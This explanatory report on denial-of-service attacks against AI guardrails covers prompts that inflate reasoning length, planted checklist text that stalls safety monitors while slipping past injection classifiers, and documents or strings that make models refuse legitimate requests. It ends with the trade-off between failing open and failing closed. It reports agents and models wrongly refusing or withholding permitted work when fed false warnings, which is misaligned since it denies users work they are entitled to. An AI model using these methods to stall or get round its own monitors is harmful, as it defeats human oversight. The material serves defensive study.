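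The attacker in Li and colleagues' study can only send prompts and see the replies. A search program turns a list of numbers into a 20-token prompt, sends it and measures the length of the reply. It then adjusts the numbers towards those that produced longer replies and repeats. The search counted as successful once a reply reached about 4,000 tokens. At the prices listed in the study, the search cost about 2 cents for DeepSeek R1 and 10 cents for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

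The main experiment used a model on a private server with 16 Ascend processors and sent it five of these prompts a minute. Throughput fell to as little as 1% of its original level, and latency rose up to 100-fold. In extreme cases the service failed completely. Many providers would allow five requests a minute, since a typical cap is ten per user.

In a separate test, Li and colleagues sent 100 hostile prompts, at ten a minute, to a server with four consumer graphics cards. The server ran a model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and replies could be up to 32,768 tokens long. Latency rose steadily over the first 40 prompts, and from this they estimated that each prompt caused about four minutes of computation. Ten prompts a minute therefore added about 40 minutes of work every minute. The server could process several replies at once, but it still fell further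 behind.

The server then ran short of memory, because a model keeps intermediate results for every unfinished reply, and these take up more space as the reply gets longer. Each card used no more than 4 gigabytes at first, but after 80 prompts the busiest one used 8, and many requests failed or timed out. The queueing formulas assume that the gate's speed stays constant however long the queue gets. This server slowed as work accumulated, so the formulas would have underestimated the harm.

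Several things limit what these results imply for a gate. The 1% is a measure of the tokens the server produced per second, not the share of legitimate requests it answered in time. The servers were also small, and saturating a provider with a thousand times the capacity would take a correspondingly larger number of hostile prompts. The harm also depends on how a server schedules requests. Gu and colleagues cite a rival attack, Fill and Squeeze, which targeted servers that regroup requests continuously as replies finish. Its developers found that long replies alone did less harm on those servers than deliberately filling the memory that requests share.

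A gate could also limit its output much more tightly than a chatbot. On the four-card server, a cap of 1,024 tokens per reply made almost no difference, and the service still slowed considerably at 256. It remained stable at 128, which Li and colleagues considered too short for ordinary users. A classifier's output is far shorter than that, but a guardrail that reasons may need more than 128 tokens.

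The search would be harder to run against a gate because it relies on the length of each reply, which someone who plants text for an agent to find usually cannot see. Prompts optimised for one model also transferred poorly to unrelated models, where most replies stayed under 800 tokens. They worked better on models trained on the same set of example answers, so an attacker who could guess which set a gate's model was trained on could prepare the prompts on another model trained on it.

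## Why can a few inputs exhaust a gate that reasons?

Planted text can make a reasoning gate's analysis dozens of times as long, so a few inputs can exhaust the gate. Unlike Li and colleagues' search, this attack doesn't require seeing the target's output. The text that Zhou and colleagues prepared on one guardrail also slowed down other models.

### Earlier attacks on output length

This line of research began with *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), which described inputs that make a neural network use far more energy and time than usual. According to Gu and colleagues, the increase was about thirtyfold on language models, and one translation system's response time rose from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. They add that a later group could not reproduce the original results. As a defence, Shumailov and colleagues proposed that engineers analyse a system's worst-case energy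 use instead of its average use.

Later attacks tried to lengthen the output, because a language model does more work for every token it writes. Some make the model less likely to produce the token that ends the output. One of these, Engorgio, made the outputs of open-source models 2 to 13 times as long. *Crabs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports an attack that needs no access to a model's internals and raises response times more than 250-fold.

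Other attacks prolong the reasoning that comes before an answer. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) put puzzles into web pages and documents that a model would read while answering someone's question. The model solved the puzzle in its hidden reasoning and then usually answered as well as before, so the user had little reason to suspect anything. On one set of questions, OpenAI's o1 used 46 times as many reasoning tokens as usual. The hardest puzzles did not use the most tokens. Three models spent an average of about 21,000 tokens on a sudoku, but only about 8,900 on a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models reason longest when a task has many small steps that they can check and redo.

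*Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) steers a model into doubting itself from its first words. A small reasoning model's answers to school mathematics problems grew from about 424 tokens to 13,346, making them 31.5 times as long. Two larger models' answers became 3.3 and 7.8 times as long. Miao and colleagues also ran the small model as a service that received 20 requests a minute. When a tenth of the requests, or two a minute, were hostile, unfinished requests piled up and replies took longer to start.

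### Text that resembles the gate's own checklist

These attacks were designed for models that answer questions or carry out tasks, and Zhou and colleagues explain why they should work badly on guardrails. A chatbot responds to whatever it reads, while a guardrail's instructions limit it to judging whether an action is safe, so if a web page contains a sudoku, the guardrail usually treats the puzzle as page content and doesn't solve it. Some earlier attacks use odd strings of tokens, which tend to work only on the model they were made for. Others set off long chains of tool calls, which give the agent more to do but don't lengthen the guardrail's analysis of any one call.

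Zhou and colleagues therefore wrote text that gives the guardrail more of its usual work. Many guardrails go through a list of risk categories, weigh the evidence for each and then rate the action. The planted text looks like a longer, more detailed version of this procedure. The guardrail treats it as part of its own instructions, rather than as untrusted material to inspect, and starts filling in every item. In one example, about 800 characters of planted text produced more than 50,000 characters of analysis.

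A short checklist can produce a very long analysis because its parts multiply. A list of ten categories and ten questions for each category takes twenty lines to write but needs a hundred answers. When Zhou and colleagues cut the planted text to a single section, the analysis was only 2.6 times its ordinary length, so most of the effect came from the size and detail of the checklist.

The guardrail's own output then helps keep it generating text. To produce each token, a language model gives different weights, known as attention, to parts of the preceding text, including its own output. In runs that looped, attention to the checklist's headings was 9.6 times as high as in ordinary runs. Average entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token, was 0.132 bits instead of 0.264. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model was filling in a form mechanically and had largely stopped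 reasoning about the action.

### Tests on eight models

Zhou and colleagues optimised their text against one open-source guardrail, TS-Guard-8B, then tested it on eight models acting as guardrails. They describe all eight as additional models, but the results include TS-Guard-8B among them, so the tests show transfer to seven.

The test cases came from three benchmarks for agents. AgentDojo has agents use tools while reading material that may contain planted instructions, ASB covers a range of safety risks, and AgentHarm consists of plainly harmful tasks. The tests used two ways of producing the text and gave 48 results. Amplification, the length of the analysis divided by its length for a harmless input of the same size, ranged from 13.2 to 63.4. The table shows the AgentDojo results for the first way of producing the text, with the harmless lengths calculated from the other two figures.

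| Model acting as guardrail | Analysis of a harmless item (characters, approx.) | Analysis of a hostile item (characters) | Amplification | Fell into a loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard-8B | 950 | 42,959 | 45.2 | Yes |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20,900 | 482,344 | 23.1 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1,400 | 80,803 | 59.2 | Yes |
| GLM-4.7 | 1,600 | 38,644 | 24.0 | No |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1,400 | 36,066 | 25.2 | No |
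| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2,200 | 61,981 | 27.7 | Yes |
| GPT-4o-mini | 700 | 14,103 | 20.6 | No |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,300 | 28,872 | 22.1 | No |

Amplification is a poor guide to the absolute amount of work. Qwen3.5-9B wrote more about a harmless item than GPT-4o-mini wrote about a hostile one. For models that fell into loops, the figures also depend on the output limit the operator sets, because a loop continues until it reaches that limit. Gu and colleagues point out that when any length attack reaches the limit, the reported factor is largely the limit divided by the ordinary length. Doubling the limit would roughly double the amplification.

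The text's effect did not depend on the exact wording of a guardrail's instructions. Zhou and colleagues tried it on three of the models with two other sets of instructions, and amplification stayed above 20.

Zhou and colleagues also tried six earlier attacks, including OverThink, Crabs and Li and colleagues' ThinkTrap. These made the analysis only 1.11 to 1.20 times as long, compared with 27.7 times for the new text. The comparison used only one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and they could reproduce two of the attacks only in part because those attacks' developers had not released the code.

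Researchers often get weak results from each other's attacks, even on ordinary models. Miao and colleagues found that Engorgio made responses 1.2 to 3.6 times as long, while four versions of OverThink produced responses about half to seven times the usual length. Kumar and colleagues measured only about a 1.1-fold increase from ReasoningBomb, another of the six, though its developers had reported a six- to sevenfold increase. Some of the earlier attacks may therefore have failed on the guardrail because they work poorly outside the conditions their developers tuned them for. Running the same puzzles on Claude 3.5 Haiku with and without a guardrail's instructions would show how much the narrow task protects the model.

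### Attacks on working agents

Zhou and colleagues also attacked guardrails inside four kinds of agent. One was the coding agent OpenHands, in which a single model does the work and rates the risk of each action. This model prioritised finishing its task over completing a checklist, so the researchers planted contradictory information about how risky the work was, which the model tried to reconcile at each step.

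This text multiplied the reasoning tokens by an average of 25.9 in a README, 11.9 in a configuration file and 5.5 in a code comment. The README had the greatest effect because the agent reads it early and it stays in the conversation history during every later check. The text also stays in the repository, where it can slow down other developers' agents. A new variant cost about 7 cents to produce, so an attacker could cheaply plant differently worded versions in many projects.

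According to Zhou and colleagues, the README raised the checking time for one task from about 138 seconds to over 59 minutes. They appear to have calculated this figure rather than timed it, since 138 seconds multiplied by 25.9 is 59.6 minutes. The calculation assumes that time grows in proportion to reasoning tokens. But an ordinary check took 9.2 seconds and used only about 84 reasoning tokens, so part of that time probably went to other work, such as reading the input, and 59 minutes may be too high. The number of tasks is also unclear, because the text describes 20 repair tasks but the results table counts successes out of three.

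OpenHands may also be a poor stand-in for commercial products. Zhou and colleagues chose it because commercial coding agents don't reveal what their guardrails write, and they describe its design as common practice, citing Claude Code's auto mode. But auto mode's reviewer is a separate model, so it is more like the guardrails in the other tests than the one in OpenHands.

The web agent used WebGuard, a guardrail that compares each proposed click or entry with a text description of the page. Zhou and colleagues built a small shop and hid their text where people could not see it but the description would include it. Over ten shopping tasks with no time limit on checks, the average check rose from 1.28 to 35.28 seconds, and average tokens per task rose from 793 to 31,203, about 39 times as many. More than half of those tokens came from a single checkout task, which used 168,045 over 15 steps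 and took almost 22 minutes. The other nine tasks averaged about 16,000 tokens, roughly 20 times the ordinary amount. The agent completed four of the ten tasks, compared with five before the attack, so the main effect here was delay.

The desktop agent's guardrail, ShieldAgent, checks whether each action targets something actually on the screen, whether it follows the safety policy, and whether it will leave the computer in a safe state. All three checks read the same screen contents, so one planted text reaches them all. Under attack, the tokens per action rose from 504 to 9,284 and the time from 12.4 to 178.6 seconds.

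This result is little evidence of what a real attacker could do. ShieldAgent's training makes it stop after about 170 tokens per check, and Zhou and colleagues had to force it to continue past that point. Two of the three checks then ran to the limit of 4,096 tokens. An attacker who can only plant text cannot force the guardrail to continue, and the researchers' own description of the attacker rules out changing how the guardrail runs. They concede that training a guardrail to be brief gives it some resistance to planted text, which is probably the more useful finding for operators.

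### One slow check can delay other agents

In the remaining tests, NeMo Guardrails checked the messages between teams of agents built with LangGraph, a toolkit for connecting agents. The longest check took 730.8 seconds, about 148 times the ordinary time. A check's effect on the average wait grows with the square of its length, so this one would add as much to the average wait as about 22,000 ordinary checks.

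Most checks took far less time than that. Planted text made them 10.3 times as long on average when it arrived in a tool's output and 8 times when it arrived in a message from another agent, but only 1.6 times when it was in the user's instruction. The effect also varied by subject, with average token use rising 12.3 times in healthcare tasks and 1.3 times in legal ones. The test covered only 25 tasks across five subjects, so a few extreme cases could account for much of this difference.

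The damage to other agents depends on how the team is organised. If one agent sends a document containing hostile text to three specialists, the guardrail has to check it three times. In a pipeline of four agents, each handover adds a delay. Zhou and colleagues found the strongest system-wide effect when a supervisor gave work to four agents that shared one guardrail, which handled one item at a time. One agent read the planted text and occupied the guardrail for more than 12 minutes. The team's throughput fell by 23.3%, and the agents that had read nothing hostile waited between 113 and 146 seconds.

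This is head-of-line blocking, but the figures are hard to reconcile. If a guardrail handles one item at a time and spends 12 minutes on one, the next item should wait most of that time, not about two minutes. The reported waits may be averages or come from different runs.

Agents that pass information along can weaken an attack by rewriting it. In these tests, the agents removed security terms and instructions about how to reason, but tables, headings and specific facts such as dates survived. Rewriting could also strengthen the attack. In one case, an agent turned the material into a table, and the guardrail's analysis grew from 135 characters to 20,425.

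### Why filters and stronger models did not help

An operator who filters out hostile text before the guardrail reads it may miss this attack. Zhou and colleagues tested a small classifier trained to detect prompt injection, which is text that tries to give an AI model unauthorised instructions. The classifier gave their text a probability below 0.001 of being an injection, while typical injections scored 1.0. The text is fluent, contains no forbidden request and reads like ordinary safety documentation, so it has few of the features such a classifier is trained to detect. Zhou and colleagues argue that perplexity filters, which look for improbable strings of words, should miss it for the same reason, but they report no test of this.

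Three guardrail products, including Llama Guard, similarly failed to flag the puzzles used by Kumar and colleagues. They think a filter built to detect puzzles unrelated to the rest of a page could catch them. A filter trained on imitation checklists might catch the attack on guardrails, but it would have to let through the real security policies and risk tables that many software projects contain.

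A limit on the length of the analysis would end the loops, but items that reach the limit may get no verdict. A tight limit can also stop a gate from working when there is no attack. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested three reasoning models, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as judges of whether prompts were safe. With a limit of 16 tokens, all three used up the allowance on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, though they judged almost perfectly with 500. Zhou and colleagues call for guardrails designed to limit their own resource use, but did not build one.

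Zhou and colleagues also considered using a more capable model as the guardrail, but they report that stronger models produce longer loops because they follow the planted checklist more faithfully. Their results are less clear. In the web test, they optimised the text against Qwen3.5-9B, whose token use rose only 2.7 times. It rose 4.5 times for DeepSeek-R1, a dedicated reasoning model, and 39.3 times for GPT-4o-mini, which does not reason at length before answering. Yet GPT-4o-mini had one of the lower amplifications in the AgentDojo tests. They suggest that a model's readiness to follow instructions matters more than the depth of its reasoning. That may be right, but they did not compare weaker and stronger versions of the same model, so whether greater capability makes a guardrail more vulnerable remains uncertain.

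### Evidence from newer models

Two of the eight models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, date from 2024, and companies have since released much stronger ones. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the guardrail attack on current models. Other recent work, such as *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), studies attacks that make agents themselves use too many tokens, for example by returning oversized tool outputs that stay in the agent's context. A guardrail that reads the agent's whole history would have to process those outputs too.

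A later revision of *OverThink* provides the closest evidence. It tests newer models, but as agents and question-answerers rather than as guardrails. Under attack, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, wrote about 3,900 reasoning tokens, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, wrote about 1,700. Kumar and colleagues conclude that newer models are more vulnerable. But these counts are totals, so part of the increase may be because the newer model reasons more in general.

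Kumar and colleagues also planted puzzles in READMEs, code and skill files (instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task). The puzzles made OpenCode, an open-source coding agent running Kimi K2.6, use 10.1 to 12.7 times as many reasoning tokens as usual. Codex with GPT-5.4 used 3.9 to 4.3 times as many as usual, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 used 1.1 to 2.8 times as many. The finished programs passed all their tests, so a developer who looked only at the results would have noticed nothing wrong.

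The small increase for Claude Code leaves out some of the extra work. Its other output, including code, grew to between 2.1 and 4.2 times the usual amount because the coding agents wrote additional files to solve the puzzles. If a gate has to approve each new file or command, a planted puzzle can add to its load even when the gate itself ignores the puzzle.

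## Can a gate be made to refuse legitimate requests without being overloaded?

An attacker can deny service without overloading the gate by causing false positives, in which the gate mistakenly blocks legitimate requests. Response times stay normal, and the operator may take the extra blocks as a sign that the gate is working well.

Safety training helps create the weakness. Models learn to refuse from examples of harmful requests, and *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, a 2026 paper on why models refuse too much, argues that harmless cues in those examples also become linked to refusal. An attacker can supply such cues to trigger a refusal.

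### Short strings in a prompt template

*LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025; first posted in 2024) is an early study of this attack. In its setting, a user's software wraps every prompt in a template, which is fixed text stored in a configuration file, and sends the result to a server that screens it. The study considers four attackers with different kinds of access. The table gives results for mixed tasks, with the inserted text at the end of the prompt in the first two rows and at the beginning in the last.

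| Attacker | Access | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| White-box injection | Can edit the template and has a copy of the safeguard model | Llama Guard 3: 98.8% |
| Black-box injection | Can edit the template but can only send the model queries | Llama Guard 3: 85.1%; GPT-3.5: 52.7%; GPT-4o: 15.5% |
| Poisoned fine-tuning | Can add examples to the model's training data | GPT-3.5: 57.4%; GPT-4o: 2.3% |
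| Poisoned fine-tuning with a backdoor | Can add training examples and also edit the template | GPT-3.5: 77.8%; GPT-4o: 12.5% |

The white-box search starts from an openly harmful request, which makes the guardrail block almost any prompt it is attached to. A program then replaces tokens, using the model's gradients (which show how small changes would affect the output) to find promising substitutes, and deletes tokens that receive little attention. It keeps short candidates that still cause blocks but no longer resemble the original request in meaning. The resulting fragment looks like nonsense to most people. Without a copy of the model, the program swaps, deletes and reorders words at random and tests the results by querying the guardrail.

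Zhang and colleagues used general questions, programming and maths problems, logic puzzles and reading tests as harmless prompts, and kept some back for testing. Adding strings of ordinary English words, which averaged 30 characters, made Llama Guard 3 block 97.4% of the test prompts. Banning a list of toxic words lengthened the strings to an average of 49 characters but didn't make them less effective. Inserting a string at a random position reduced its effect, and long prompts were harder to block than short ones.

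Later versions of Llama Guard were more vulnerable to the attack. Its average success rate across the seven white-box settings was 75.5% on the first version and 93.2% on the third. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that guardrail developers had neglected false positives.

Zhang and colleagues overstate their fine-tuning result in the introduction, where they write that 20 poisoned examples made ChatGPT refuse 78% of prompts. The model was GPT-3.5, and the 78% applies only to prompts containing an innocent-looking trigger phrase, so the attacker needs access to both the training data and the victim's template. Ten examples without a trigger produced a refusal rate of 57.4%. GPT-4o was much more resistant, which they attribute to reasoning, but that explanation is doubtful because GPT-4o doesn't write out a chain of reasoning before it answers.

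The need for access is the main limit on all four attacks. Someone who can rewrite a user's configuration files can usually break the software outright. A hidden string is stealthier, because the user sees policy refusals and may well blame the provider. An attacker could also publish a template and wait for people to adopt it, which requires no break-in.

Deleting the string ends the attack, but somebody has to find it first. Zhang and colleagues tried two automatic defences, randomly altering prompts and adding specially optimised protective text, which cut the attack's success rate to about 40% at best. The defences also left the guardrail catching fewer than 30% of unsafe prompts and blocking more than 10% of safe ones when nobody was attacking.

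All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are history rather than a guide to current products.

### Attacks through public material

An attacker doesn't need the victim's template if they can plant the trigger in something the victim will fetch. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) altered photographs of everyday scenes so that a guardrail's internal representation of each one moved towards its representations of violent, sexual and other forbidden images. The attacker posts the altered photographs publicly, and people who upload them to an image editor or a chatbot get a refusal.

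Shi and colleagues tested four open guardrails for images, using questions that the attack had not been tuned on. At the stronger setting, where each colour value could shift by up to 6% of its range, between 75.6% and 85.9% of attempts caused a false block. They call the changes imperceptible, though shifts of that size can show as grain in smooth areas. Compressing or blurring the images helped only a little. At the weaker setting, the best of three such treatments reduced the attack's success rate on one guardrail from 78.4% to 61.4%.

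The attacker could also choose which violation a picture was blocked for. About 80% of the pictures designed to trigger Llama Guard 3 Vision's category for sex-related crimes were blocked under that category, which could matter a good deal to a user whose account is at risk.

However, the attacker needs a copy of the target's guardrail. Pictures made for one guardrail fooled the others less than 4% of the time. Shi and colleagues see this as an advantage for a company that wants to sabotage a competitor without harming its own service. For most attackers, needing a copy is a serious obstacle, because many commercial guardrails are secret. These measurements are newer than those on Llama Guard 3, but they don't show how well the guardrails in the leading commercial services would resist the attack.

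Anthropic documented a fixed string that made Claude return a refusal, so that developers could test how their software handled one. Attackers could use the same string without having to search for a trigger. The blog post *Blocking Claude* reported that anyone could make Claude end a conversation by putting the string in a file or web page that it read. *The Refusal String Attack* (2026), a first-person account apparently written by an AI agent, describes someone posting the string on the agent's Wikipedia talk page, after which every scheduled run that fetched the page stopped. Nobody seems to have corroborated that story. Anthropic had patched the behaviour by May 2026, according to Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service*.

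Plain prose can have a similar effect on agents. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) reports that false warnings in untrusted content made tool-using agents withhold legitimate actions, and that instructions to put caution first could make this worse. The experiments used artificial tasks in a sandbox. The results fit what Zhou and colleagues noticed in OpenHands, where planted text led to false risk ratings.

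### Documents that make a model refuse to answer

Many question-answering systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program called the retriever picks a few documents from a collection and an LLM uses them to answer. The LLM is trained to refuse dangerous requests, and this training acts as a built-in gate. If outsiders can add to the collection, as they can on Wikipedia or Reddit, an attacker can try to trigger a refusal by adding a document.

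Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Hoist with His Own Petard*, planted short, blatantly harmful requests, so that the LLM refused the user's innocent question along with them. This approach has become much less effective. When a later team repeated it on one set of questions, it blocked 74.8% of them on Llama 3 8B but only 5.6% on the much newer GPT-5.2.

*When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from ThinkTrap's) presents TabooRAG, an attack that plants one document per question. The document contains no instructions. It describes an invented situation in which the subject of the question is legally restricted or dangerous to discuss. If the question asks who someone is, for example, the document might mention a fictitious court order protecting that person's identity. The LLM treats this as evidence and declines to answer.

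The attacker prepares the document without touching the target:

1. An LLM writes several imitation documents on the question, to stand in for the ones the target would retrieve.
2. It drafts a blocking document that opens with a paraphrase of the question, so that a retriever will rank it highly.
3. A substitute retriever checks the ranking. If the draft ranks too low, the LLM tries again.
4. A substitute LLM answers the question from all the documents, and a judge model decides whether the answer is a refusal. If it isn't, the LLM revises the draft or changes its approach.

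The attack stores successful approaches in a library and reuses them on similar questions. Without the library, its success rate on GPT-5.2 fell from 76.3% to 46.3%.

Li and colleagues tested nine LLMs on 200 questions from each of three standard collections, leaving out questions that an LLM couldn't answer even without the attack. TabooRAG blocked between 46% and 94.5% of the rest. GPT-5.2 was among the most affected, at 76.3%, 68.5% and 94.5% on the three collections. These figures include responses in which the LLM said it was unable to answer, as well as refusals on safety grounds.

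Unlike Shi and colleagues' pictures, the documents worked well on models they were not made for. Documents prepared on Llama 3 8B blocked GPT-5.2 from answering 83.3% of the questions in one collection. Li and colleagues attribute this to similar safety training across companies, which teaches models to refuse over much the same risks. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know which model a service runs.

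Getting the document retrieved was harder than getting the LLM to refuse. On the first collection, GPT-5.2's retriever found the document for 82.4% of questions and the attack succeeded for 76.3%, so the LLM refused about nine times in ten when the document was retrieved.

No defence worked consistently. A second check on whether each refusal was justified barely helped, presumably because the planted document supplies a good reason for refusing. A fake-news detector cut the attack's success rate on GPT-5.2 from 76.3% to 53.7% on one collection but made almost no difference on another. When Li and colleagues left out invented details such as named files and dated events, a plausibility filter rejected most of the documents and the success rate fell to 11.1%. An operator who could check whether a cited court order exists might therefore stop many of these attacks, though Li and colleagues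 didn't test this.

### The parallel with account lockout

Websites have long had a simpler version of this problem. To stop people guessing passwords, a site may lock an account after, say, five wrong attempts. Anyone who knows the username can then lock the owner out by typing five wrong passwords, without ever getting into the account. This can happen even when the rule works as designed.

In both cases, an outsider can fake the evidence that triggers the defence, and somebody else suffers the penalty. Sites reduce the problem by slowing down repeated guesses instead of locking the account, by counting failures separately for each source, or by letting the owner in from a familiar device. A gate can likewise track who supplied the evidence. A warning on a stranger's web page should count for less than one from the user or the operator. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, agents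 that checked the origin of warnings completed more of their tasks, although this defence had limits when origins were forged.

Inducing false positives most resembles a denial-of-service attack when repeated blocks trigger a suspension or pause. Some services suspend users whose uploads keep failing a check, and Claude Code's auto mode pauses after repeated blocks. An attacker who induces a few false positives in such a system could also stop work that the gate would have allowed.

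A penalty can make a false positive much more harmful, even with no attacker involved, as happened in 2026 at Discord, a chat platform. Its software compares uploaded images with known harmful material. According to a company statement quoted in GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts*, this matching can go wrong, so a member of staff reviews every flagged image, and the user's uploads should only pause in the meantime. A bug banned the accounts instead and kept the bans in place after reviewers had cleared the users.

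About 8,200 accounts lost access this way between May and early July, and another 200 followed in a single weekend over pictures of grids, such as chessboards and Minecraft inventories. One user reported being permanently suspended for child sexual abuse material after posting a Minecraft screenshot (Dellinger, 2026, *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*). Discord apologised and said it had reinstated everyone affected.

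Discord has more than 200 million monthly users, according to Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug*, so the bans hit roughly one in 24,000. A monitor that tracked only the overall ban rate could easily have missed them. The designers had planned for false positives, but the harm came from a fault in the step meant to make them harmless.

### How induced refusals compare with overload

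| | Overload | Induced refusal |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | Many accounts or machines, or text that takes a long time to check | A way to add material to other people's requests, and some idea of what the gate blocks |
| Who loses service | Potentially everyone who shares the gate | People whose requests include the planted material |
| What the operator sees | Long delays and timeouts | Normal speed and more blocks |
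| What helps | Rate limits, limits on the work per item, load shedding, more capacity | Checks on the origin of evidence, test requests, a quick way to appeal |

Overloading a gate usually does more damage for the effort than making it refuse legitimate requests. The gate in the earlier example, with 30 legitimate items a second, saturates when an attacker adds about 25 one-second items a minute, and everyone waits. TabooRAG takes about nine LLM calls and 17,000 tokens per question, so blocking a thousand different questions would take about 17 million tokens and a thousand planted documents, and users with other questions would notice nothing.

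Refusals suit an attacker with a narrow target, such as a competitor's product or a subject the attacker wants nobody to ask about. An attacker who floods the example gate directly has to send about 35,000 resource-intensive items a day to keep it saturated, whereas a planted document keeps causing refusals without further work until somebody removes it.

Extra capacity does not prevent induced refusals, and a rate limit on users' requests does little, because the blocked requests come from legitimate users at an ordinary rate. An operator could regularly send harmless test requests through the templates and document collections that customers use. A sudden run of blocks would reveal a planted trigger, provided the tests included the affected material.

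Another option is to block an item only if two different guardrails agree. That would have defeated nearly all of Shi and colleagues' pictures, which rarely triggered a second guardrail. It would probably do much less against TabooRAG, whose documents work across models. It would also let through any harmful item that only one guardrail missed, so the operator would gain availability but lose some safety.

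## Should a gate that cannot answer block requests or let them through?

Whether a gate that cannot answer should block a request depends mainly on what the requested action could do. Blocking is usually right if the action is irreversible and could cause serious harm. Letting requests through often makes sense when mistakes would do little harm and an outage would do a lot. A single default for all actions, chosen with normal conditions in mind, is likely to work badly during an attack.

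### The case for blocking

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed "fail-safe defaults" among eight principles for designing secure systems. Under this principle, a system refuses access unless it finds a reason to grant it. One of their reasons was that people soon notice a fault that makes a system refuse legitimate requests, while a fault that lets forbidden requests through may go unnoticed in ordinary use.

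Users complain when a fail-closed gate stalls, but they may notice only a short delay when a fail-open gate does, so the operator has to monitor timeouts to discover that requests are passing unchecked.

Failing open also encourages attackers to overload the gate, since an attacker who can't get a forbidden action approved can try to make the gate too busy to judge it. Security engineers faced this problem long before AI gates. In *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, Ptacek and Newsham (1998) examined network intrusion detectors, which read copies of passing traffic and raise an alarm if they see signs of an attack. These detectors don't hold traffic back, so if one fails, traffic continues unwatched. Ptacek and Newsham called them inherently fail-open, unlike a good firewall, which cuts off the network when it crashes. The attacker wants to disable the detector without losing access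 to the machines it watches.

One of their methods is to send items that take a lot of work to process. Networks sometimes split packets into fragments, which the detector has to put back in order. Many detectors kept the fragments in a simple list and searched it whenever another arrived, so searches took longer as the list grew. An attacker could keep the processor busy by sending traffic in the smallest possible fragments. Unread packets then filled the available memory, and the computer dropped later ones before they reached the detector. The detector was also easier to exhaust than the machines it protected, because it had to follow the traffic of all of them. A guardrail shared by many agents has much the same weakness.

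Some systems fail open, apparently without anyone having decided that they should. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 496 places where 40 open-source agent systems call an LLM. They found 146 gaps in which the program responded to an invalid reply by using a default or treating the failure as a normal result. For example, the article-writing program STORM asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and rejects it only if the reply begins with "No", so a garbled reply counts as approval. Gemini CLI's optional policy check similarly treated failed requests as permission. Few of the gaps were dangerous in practice. Weng and colleagues judged 23 to be technically exploitable, and correcting the default would have hindered the attack in only one of those.

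### The case for letting requests through

Most requests are legitimate, so a fail-closed gate that stalls mainly blocks people who have done nothing wrong. The stall may well be an accident. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had a major outage on 18 November 2025, and visitors to its customers' websites saw error pages. Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage to a change in database permissions that doubled the size of a file used by its bot-detection system, which relies on a machine-learning classifier. An attack caused neither this outage nor a 25-minute one on 5 December, which Cloudflare attributed to configuration changes meant to protect against a newly discovered vulnerability.

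Cloudflare concluded that its software should not have dropped requests when a configuration file was faulty. It planned to have the software return to a known good configuration or pass traffic without a bot score. Google reached a similar conclusion after a cloud outage in June 2025. In its incident report, reposted by its customer Ventrata, Google promised to make checks fail open in Service Control, a component that handles requests to Google's services.

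These incidents don't show how often gate outages are accidental, though they fit Huang and colleagues' finding that engineers' mistakes often trigger metastable failures. The cause matters because an accidental fault usually affects harmful and legitimate items alike. When it does, the unchecked items are no more dangerous than the usual traffic.

A fail-closed gate also lets anyone who can stall it block every request that must pass through it. Ptacek and Newsham described a related danger in detectors that automatically blocked suspicious traffic. An attacker could forge packets that seemed to come from the servers a network uses to look up internet addresses, and the detector would block those servers.

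### Weighing the two costs

Massacci, in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, notes that a US Department of Homeland Security catalogue tells organisations to select an appropriate failure mode but doesn't explain how. As a starting point, suppose an unchecked item is harmful with probability q, the harm would cause a loss of H, and blocking a legitimate item causes a loss of B.

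- Letting the item through costs qH on average.
- Blocking it costs (1 − q)B on average.

Blocking is better when qH is greater than (1 − q)B, which rearranges to

q > B/(H + B).

If H is 10,000 and B is 10, the threshold is 10/10,010, or about 0.1%, so the operator should block if more than about one unchecked item in a thousand is harmful. Traffic can therefore be 99.8% legitimate and still be too dangerous to let through.

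B may rise as a stall continues, because a user may hardly care about a one-minute delay but lose a day's work if the gate stays down. If B rises from 10 to 100, the threshold rises to about 1%, so the better default can change during a single outage.

Estimating q takes a fair amount of data. An operator who has examined 3,000 randomly chosen items and found none harmful can be about 95% confident that q is below 0.1%. That estimate applies only to the conditions under which the operator collected the items.

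### How an attacker changes the odds

The relevant q is the share of harmful items among those the gate fails to check, and an attacker can influence it. Suppose one item in 10,000 is harmful on an ordinary day. If the gate fails at random, the average loss is 1 from letting an item through and about 10 from blocking it, so failing open is clearly better.

If an attacker makes harmful items 50 times as likely to time out as legitimate ones, about one in 200 timed-out items is harmful, which is five times the threshold. The average loss from letting a timed-out item through is then about 50, while the loss from blocking it is still about 10. Fail-closed becomes the better default, even though the attacker hasn't sent any more harmful items than before.

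A timeout can therefore be evidence that an item is harmful, but it isn't always. The text that Zhou and colleagues planted in web pages and software projects also slowed checks on legitimate actions. An attacker who only wants to disrupt a service could make thousands of harmless actions time out, which would lower q and make blocking very disruptive. The operator can't tell from the number of timeouts whether an attacker wants to disrupt the service or get a harmful action through.

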